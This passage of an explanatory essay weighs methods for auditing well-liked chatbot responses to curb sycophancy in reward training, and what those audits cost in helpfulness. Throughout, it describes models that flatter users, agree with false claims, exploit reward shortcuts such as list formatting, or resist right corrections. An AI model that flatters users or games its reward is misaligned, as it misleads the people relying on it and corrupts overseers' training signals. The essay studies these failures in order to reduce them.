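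Heart reactions need different treatment. If a developer records a flattering review as having no heart even though users liked it, the heart predictor will be trained on false data and will be worse at forecasting users' reactions to new versions of the chatbot. The developer can instead keep the heart and store the audit's verdict separately, then use each for its own purpose.

### Flattening high rewards

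A developer can also limit how much any response gains from a very high score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward r with

flattened reward = ln(sigmoid(r − r_ref))

where r_ref is the score of a reference response that is already good. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the sigmoid gives the chance that raters prefer the response to the reference, so the new reward is the logarithm of that chance. Below the reference, the flattened reward rises almost as quickly as the original. Above it, there is little left to gain, because a chance cannot exceed 100%.

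The table shows how much training at β = 1 multiplies a response's probability relative to the reference response.

| Score relative to the reference | Chance of beating the reference | Multiplier with the original reward | Multiplier with the flattened reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 403 | 2.0 |

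Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on the original reward raises the probability of the second response relative to the first by a factor of about ten, although people would hardly notice the difference between them. With the flattened reward, the factor is 1.01.

The researchers suggest setting the reference score at the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses to the same prompt. Suppose again that 10% of reviews of the houseplant plan are flattering and score 3, while the rest are corrections that score 1. The 85th percentile is then 1. Flattery would rise to 16% of reviews at β = 1, instead of 45%, and to 26% at β = 2, instead of 86%.

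So flattening slows the spread of flattery without stopping it, and requires no audits. But it also slows the spread of excellent responses. If the 10% had been outstanding reviews, they too would have reached only 16%. Flattening does keep the responses in the same order, which a penalty on popular responses would not. A developer could also flatten high rewards provisionally and restore the full reward to responses that pass an audit, which would bring the method closer to the proposal.

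In tests with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, models trained on flattened rewards did better than models trained on the original rewards at every level of KL divergence. They also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. A larger reward model and another version of PaLM 2 evaluated the results. The larger reward model had learned from the same human preferences, so it could not have revealed a fault that raters generally liked. Using zero as the reference for every prompt made the results worse, because scores on different prompts have no common scale.

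### Penalizing agreement with false claims

If auditors can identify a particular fault, the developer can subtract reward for that fault alone. Shapira and colleagues work out how large the penalty for agreeing with a false claim must be to stop optimization from making such agreement more common:

smallest sufficient penalty = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

As before, m₁ and m₀ are average weights e^(βr), here for agreeing and correcting responses respectively. The penalty is zero when correcting responses already have the higher average weight. The researchers prove that training with this penalty gives the model closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than the base policy.

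For the houseplant reviews, the penalty is 2, the difference between the two scores. Both kinds of review then have the same reward, and flattery stays at 10% however strong the optimization is. When scores vary, the penalty depends on β. In the earlier example, corrections scored 1, most flattering responses scored 0, and a few flattering responses scored 5. No penalty is needed there at β = 0.5, but at β = 2 the penalty has to be 1.7.

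The penalty only keeps agreement at its original rate, so a base policy that flatters too much will keep doing so. It also subtracts the same amount from all agreeing responses to a prompt, so training still favours the most appealing flattery among them. A response that agrees with a true claim loses nothing, but if the detector wrongly treats the user's claim as false, the answer "Yes, $7 a box before advertising" would lose the full 2 points.

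Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty that holds agreement constant on average. Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a response can support a claim by leaving things out. A model in training may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Regular audits of unpenalized responses could show when this starts.

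The researchers did not test the formula, but a similar penalty has worked on a small scale. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, after scaling the score so that it usually varied three quarters as much as the reward did. Subtracting a negative score raises the reward, so a response that passed this check could end up with a higher reward than before.

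The test used 300 poems. The user said that they liked or disliked each poem, and GPT-4 judged how much more positive the model's comments were when the user liked it. As N rose to 32 in best-of-N sampling, this gap grew with the original reward and shrank with the penalty. The test did not measure whether the comments remained useful, and opinions about poems have no correct answer. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals, and other researchers have found that such probes can fail on unfamiliar data.

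### Counting delight only when the answer is helpful

When approval is added to other rewards, a response can make up for poor substance by being very pleasing. For example, if the flattering houseplant review scores 1 for helpfulness and 4 for delight, and the correction scores 3 and 1, the flattering review wins 5 to 4. Han and colleagues suggested counting delight only when helpfulness is high. If that means a score of at least 2, the correction wins 4 to 1. A response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for delight still gets all 7 points.

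They expected this to allow a farewell at the natural end of a conversation without rewarding repeated ones, but left testing it to future work. Its success would depend on the helpfulness score. If that score comes from raters who also missed the $5 loss, the flattering review could pass the condition. An audit would give a better-informed measure of helpfulness for the responses with the highest predicted delight.

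A fixed threshold also creates a sudden jump in reward, so training strongly rewards getting just above it. The flattened rewards of Wang and colleagues require both qualities more smoothly. Each flattened reward is the logarithm of a chance, so if judgments of the two qualities are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that a response is good in both respects. In Wang and colleagues' example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality, and another does so 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Adding the original rewards makes the two responses equal. With flattened rewards, training at β = 1 favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

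### Using top responses to sharpen the criteria

An audit can also show what the reward fails to measure. If a flattering review and an honest one get equal scores, comparing them could suggest a new criterion, such as whether the response states that each box loses money. Zhang and colleagues tested a general version of this idea. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, then compared the two highest-scored responses from a pool and revised the rubric to distinguish them. The researchers repeated this several times with new pairs.

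In one medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had the same score. The revised rubric had a criterion for saying that urgent imaging was necessary to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on rewards from each version of the rubrics. They compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "great" responses in the table came from stronger models than the "good" ones. The last column shows how often the rubrics and GPT-4.1 ranked a pair of high-quality responses in the same order, on a separate sample of prompts.

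| Rubrics | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Agreement on high-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers counted ties as wrong, so agreement below 50% does not mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing. The initial rubrics still worked poorly in training. Training the model to imitate strong answers gave a health win rate of 25.8%, better than training on the initial rubrics. During longer training in health and finance, models trained with the initial rubrics improved early and then declined rapidly, while those trained with rubrics refined on several diverse pairs held their gains for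 much longer.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so part of the improvement could come from a closer match to its own preferences. The researchers chose this setup to study over-optimization without a mismatch between the source of the rubrics and the final judge. On a medical test with criteria from experts, which is a more independent check, the score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

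These experiments used top responses because they were good, whereas the proposal treats them as possibly bad. If both responses in a pair flatter the user, comparing them might produce a criterion that rewards the more skilful flattery. An auditor would therefore need to supply at least one response known to be sound, or tell the model what was wrong with the popular one. New criteria can also introduce new faults. The most common kind of revision, at 16.7%, was to require explicit statements or justifications, which a model can often provide by adding text. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes looking for faults in rubrics and repairing them before training.

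Revising the criteria changes the score of every response to a prompt, including unflagged ones. A popular response that passed its audit can therefore lose points if it lacks something a new criterion requires. Rescoring a set of responses that auditors have approved would reveal this before the revised rubric is used.

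## What the scrutiny costs in helpfulness

Most well-liked responses are probably liked because they are good. People who put a heart on a clear explanation or a working program are usually right, and much of the agreement raters prefer is with true claims. Auditors make mistakes, and under the proposal they would make them on the responses people liked best. The developer could pay experts to overrule its users and end up with a model that disputes users who are right, withholds praise they have earned and writes in a colder tone.

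### How many good responses an audit would reject

Suppose a trigger flags 1,000 responses, of which 100 have a defect. The audit catches 80% of the defects and wrongly rejects 10% of the good responses. If the developer removed every response that failed, they would discard 80 defective responses and 90 good ones. Although the audit is fairly accurate, it rejects more good responses than defective ones because the flagged set contains nine times as many good responses.

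An audit removes more defective responses than good ones only when

defect rate > false-flag rate / (false-flag rate + catch rate)

which in this example is 0.1 / 0.9, or 11%. The table shows how the balance changes. Three of its defect rates are the sycophancy rates that Anthropic found in conversations about personal guidance, relationships and spirituality, as Willison quotes them. Anthropic did not select those conversations for high approval, so the rates among flagged responses could be higher or lower.

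| Defect rate among 1,000 flagged responses | Defective removed | Good removed, 10% false flags | Good removed, 2% false flags | Defective removed after two reviews | Good removed after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| 9% (guidance) | 72 | 91 | 18 | 58 | 9 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 18 | 64 | 9 |
| 25% (relationships) | 200 | 75 | 15 | 160 | 8 |
| 38% (spirituality) | 304 | 62 | 12 | 243 | 6 |

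In the last two columns, a failed audit leads to a second review instead of removal. Another auditor, who also wrongly rejects 10% of good responses, rechecks each failure, and the developer removes only what both reject. At a 10% defect rate, this takes 170 extra reviews, saves 81 of the 90 good responses that failed the first audit, and lets 16 more defects through. These figures assume that the two auditors make mistakes independently. If the second auditor repeated half of the first one's false flags, the developer would still lose 45 good responses.

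A false-flag rate of 10% is realistic for an AI auditor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked a grader against human labels and found that it caught every inappropriately agreeable response but wrongly flagged 14% of the others. At those rates, an audit of the 1,000 responses would remove all 100 defective ones and about 129 good ones.

But counting only removals makes the audit look worse than it is. In the original example, 830 responses remain and 20 of them are defective, so the defect rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. A developer with plenty of data can spare the 90 good responses that were removed. The damage is greater if failed responses stay in training with a low reward, because the model then learns to avoid what those 90 did well.

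It also matters which good responses the audit rejects. Suppose 200 of the 900 good responses contain praise or agreement that the user deserved, and 80 of the 90 false flags fall on them. The audit then rejects 40% of those responses but only 1.4% of the other good ones, and the reward model learns to penalize praise. To catch this, a developer could give auditors responses that experts have already confirmed, such as "Yes, $7 a box before advertising", and measure the false-flag rate on those alone.

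Leaving warranted agreement unexamined also has a drawback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement for the right reason, and a model may still learn that agreeing is rewarded in general. Examples in which a well-liked response corrects the user would weaken that association, but an audit that only removes responses does not add any.

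### Clear preferences as training data

A trigger based on high approval or wide margins would pick out many of the clearest preferences in the data, and these may be the most useful ones to train on. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that most preference datasets have only one label per pair. If 60% of raters would choose response A, a single label favoring A doesn't show how narrow that preference is. Asking more raters would fix this, but by the paper's calculation, estimating the split to within 10 percentage points takes 97 judgments when raters are evenly divided and 35 when 90% prefer one response.

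They therefore look for pairs where a single label is nearly right anyway. They train an initial reward model on all the data and calculate each pair's preference difference:

preference difference = |r(A) − r(B)|

Their theory compares the training loss from single labels with the loss that unlimited labels would give. The mean squared gap between the two is

[Var(p) + (1 − E[p])²] × E[(r(A) − r(B))²]

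where p is the chance that raters choose the response labelled as preferred. The first factor shrinks when preferences are strong and similar in strength. However, the second factor grows when only pairs with large differences remain, so the formula alone does not prove that dropping the close pairs helps.

The experiments are better evidence. Lin and colleagues sorted the pairs in HH-RLHF by preference difference, made selections ranging from the top 40% to the whole dataset, and trained reward models and then chat models on each selection. They did the same with random selections of equal size for comparison. GPT-4 judged how often each chat model's answers beat the dataset's preferred responses. The table gives the best result for each way of selecting pairs.

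| Model | All pairs | Random selection | Largest differences | Share kept in the best filtered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, direct preference optimization | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

When GPT-4 relabelled 512 of the pairs 12 times each, it also agreed with the original label on 83% of the pairs in the fifth with the largest differences. This is compatible with the earlier point that lopsided comparisons carry little information, because that point concerns which new comparisons to collect. Lin and colleagues were choosing among existing labels, and the labels on close pairs are often wrong.

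Filtering helped only up to a point. Results generally got worse when the researchers kept 40% of the data instead of 60%, although the smallest model did best at 40%. They suspect that very consistent preferences teach the reward model an oversimplified idea of what people want. So the strongest preferences are not enough by themselves, but this is not evidence that they do harm. On tests for sycophancy and other unwanted behaviour, the filtered reward models' scores varied a lot but tended to be slightly better than the unfiltered model's. That counts against the idea that flattery is concentrated in the clearest preferences, at least for HH-RLHF, whose raters were paid crowd-workers rather than ordinary users.

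An audit removes very little data. If a trigger flags 5% of the data and 17% of the flagged responses fail, as in the example above, training loses less than 1% of its examples. Lin and colleagues discarded about half of theirs and got better models. A rule that lowered the reward of every popular response would reduce helpfulness much more, because it would weaken all the clear preferences to deal with a few bad ones. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of removing only the strongest preferences that fail a check.

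### Telling excellent responses from good ones

Even a small loss could matter if it affects the comparisons between excellent and good responses. A reward model learns how to rank the top responses from these comparisons, and strong optimization depends on that ranking.

Zhang and colleagues' formula, which rates quality from 0 to 1, gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the reward model can still recognize the top tenth of responses but ranks the responses within that tenth at random, average quality at β = 10 falls only from 0.900 to 0.895. At β = 50 it falls from 0.98 to 0.95, so the optimized model writes typical top-tenth responses instead of the best few percent. In a medical answer, this may mean that the model describes a serious condition correctly but doesn't tell the patient to get a scan today.

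This is an extreme case, since an audit would remove only some of these examples. The proposal also returns a response to training with its full score once an expert has confirmed that it deserves that score. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, closely comparing excellent answers improved the scoring criteria, which suggests that such confirmed examples would be valuable. The experiments did not test returning audited responses to the data.

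### Models that stop accepting corrections

A model can also become less sycophantic by becoming stubborn. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* gives an example of what it calls incorrect disagreement, in which the user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model answers 5. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for a similar fault in 1,000 cases where a model first answered wrongly and a simulated user then offered the right answer but said they were not sure. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted the correction only 27% to 47% of the time. Models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches them to reason about their uncertainty, accepted it 65% to 80% of the time and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

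In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note with evidence for the right answer. A model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

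The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this made Llama 3.1 8B give way 33 percentage points less often, but it also made the model accept good evidence 49 to 54 points less often. Three of the four models gave way less on every dataset after training, but in 9 of those 12 cases they became worse at accepting evidence on at least one measure, sometimes only slightly. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, had resisted pressure best before training and gave way more afterwards. Training on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting good evidence improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 cases.

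The same pattern appears in much stronger models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) added suggested answers to multiple-choice questions. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 looked far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time compared with Sonnet's 78%, but it also adopted suggestions from a source described as reliable only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions to resist the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Across models, the reduction in responsiveness to users and the reduction in responsiveness to reliable sources had a correlation of about 0.9.

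Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the models followed the user's mistaken belief about as often as when the user would see it. Some deference to users therefore seems to come from giving too much weight to whatever is in the conversation, and auditing popular responses might do little to reduce it.

The trade-off does not always appear. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models gave in less to wrong opinions without necessarily becoming worse at accepting right ones. The studies that did find a trade-off trained or instructed models to resist users in general, whereas an audit is supposed to pass a response that agrees with a correct user. An audit might therefore avoid the problem, but this has not been tested. To find out, a developer would have to measure both resistance to wrong opinions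 and acceptance of right ones. The measure that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on, how often pressure turns a correct answer into a wrong one, would not be enough on its own, because a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answers.

### Warmth and accuracy

If audits made a model colder, its answers might get worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the closest experiment on this question in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

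The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, and by 7.4 points on average. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. A developer relying on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics could have missed the problem, because those scores barely changed. The one exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one of those tests.

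As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning by itself was not the cause.

This weakens one objection to the proposal. A colder model may be less pleasant, but it isn't necessarily less accurate. The experiment also gives a reason to check pleasing responses, since training models to be warmer made them wrong more often. However, the warm style included validating language, so the training may have taught some of the sycophancy directly. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and commercial developers use more elaborate training.

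Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would preserve both qualities. An audit could help find such examples, because a response that users loved and an expert then confirmed is likely to be both pleasant and right. Li and colleagues similarly recommend reducing the reward for user satisfaction only where it conflicts with a needed correction, and keeping supportive behaviour otherwise.

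### How users reacted to less agreeable versions of ChatGPT

GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back. It then made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question" and "great start". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its internal tests. If so, a developer can restore some warmth without bringing back the sycophancy, although "good question" is excessive praise when the question is ordinary.

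When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. By then, *Fortune* reported, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The loss is still serious for some people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when their companion's personality changed.

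Some users, by contrast, find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, as TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* describes a different problem with GPT-5.2 Instant, which could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) credits user feedback for an update that cut needless caveats and dead ends. An audit of popular responses would not have found these faults, because people disliked the responses that had them.

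These episodes don't measure what is lost by reducing flattery, because GPT-5's launch also took away a model that people had chosen and grown used to, and the angriest users are not a random sample. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are better evidence. They suggest a real commercial cost, since participants were about 13% more likely to say they would return to a sycophantic adviser. Facebook also lost visits when it demoted posts that users called bad for the world. But lower approval doesn't necessarily mean lower helpfulness. When Meta trained its chatbot to get more hearts, it got them but became less helpful, so some of the approval lost through an audit may have been worth little to users.

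### Expert time and delay

OpenAI's human code reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each answer. At that pace, auditing the 1,000 flagged responses would take 833 hours. If 10% have a defect and the audit catches 80 of them, removing each defect takes more than 10 hours of expert time, or about 15 hours with the second review. At a defect rate of 38%, a single review takes under three hours per defect. The time per defect therefore depends mostly on how accurately the trigger picks out defective responses.

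A developer could lower the cost by having AI critics such as CriticGPT screen the flagged responses and sending only the doubtful ones to experts. Spending the money on more ordinary preference labels instead would help little in a large dataset. Aouad and colleagues found that extra comparisons bring only slow gains, and the new labels would share whatever bias the old ones had.

Delay is a minor problem for stored data but a serious one during reinforcement learning, because the model keeps changing and may no longer write the audited response when the verdict arrives a week later. Human audits are therefore better suited to the reward model, which the developer can correct with the latest verdicts before each run. The developer can use AI auditors during the run.

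### Raters who avoid top marks

If top marks are questioned, paid raters may stop giving them, which would erase the difference between excellent and good responses. Suppose a rater gives 5 out of 5 to 100 responses, 10 of which have a defect. The same audit as before would report 17 of those marks to the rater as mistakes, even though 9 of the 17 were correct. A rater who gave every response a 4 would have had none questioned. Payment rules do affect how people judge. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the pay scheme discouraged evaluators from saying they were unsure about a program.

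The simplest fix is to audit the response rather than the rater, so that a failed audit doesn't affect anyone's pay or record. A developer could also base the trigger on the reward model's prediction, so that no particular mark leads to a check. If the developer wants to hold raters to account, it can count a 4 that should have been a 5 as an error too. These precautions are sensible, but nobody appears to have tested them on preference data.

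Ordinary users have no pay to lose, but they can stop reacting to messages. Meta's users put a heart on about one message in a thousand, and a chatbot that asked them to justify each heart would probably get fewer. An audit that users never see avoids this, but people will then review private conversations unless the developer uses AI auditors or asks for consent.

### Overruling what users say they like

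An adult who asks for encouragement and likes what they get may not want a stranger to decide that it was bad for them. Encouragement can also do some good. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project whose researchers doubt that sycophancy is always harmful. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which the model moves its answer away from the facts towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, in which it delivers the answer with flattery and reassurance. A nervous new employee might do better with more reassurance, and an experienced manager with none. The researchers are varying both kinds and measuring how well people make decisions, but the study is still under way.

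An audit can check what a response says about the facts and leave the tone to the user. The person with the houseplant plan wants a business that makes money, so telling them about the $5 loss serves their own goal, and the response can be as kind about it as they like. Approval also remains part of the reward, as it does at OpenAI, where user approval is one signal among several.

This reply is weaker for personal and moral questions, where there may be no fact to check and the auditor's values could replace the user's. Someone who wants support in leaving a job or a marriage may have good reasons that an auditor can't see. But some of these conversations affect other people. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants became less willing to apologize after flattering advice, and the people they might have apologized to didn't rate that advice. A developer could limit audits of personal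 advice to plain errors, neglected dangers and one-sided judgments of people outside the conversation, and let users choose the tone.

### Auditing without taking reward away

A developer who worries about false flags can audit popular responses without changing their rewards. The developer could use the results to estimate the defect rate, improve the scoring criteria and find where new training examples are needed. A false flag would do no direct harm, but all 100 defective responses in the example would stay in the data, compared with 20 if the developer removed the responses that failed the audit.

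Anthropic has done something similar, but it selected conversations by subject rather than approval. It looked for sycophancy in conversations about personal guidance, found that relationships were a particular problem, and wrote artificial conversations to train its next models. Sycophancy in relationship guidance fell by half between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Other changes may have contributed, and Anthropic did not report whether the newer model became less likely to agree with users who were right.

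A milder penalty could give a response that fails the audit the average reward for its prompt, which would remove its advantage without training the model to avoid it. In the first houseplant example, where flattering reviews scored 3 and corrections scored 1, the average is 1.2. With that reward, flattery would rise from 10% of reviews to 12% at β = 1, instead of to 45%. An excellent review that the audit rejected by mistake would also become slightly more common instead of disappearing.
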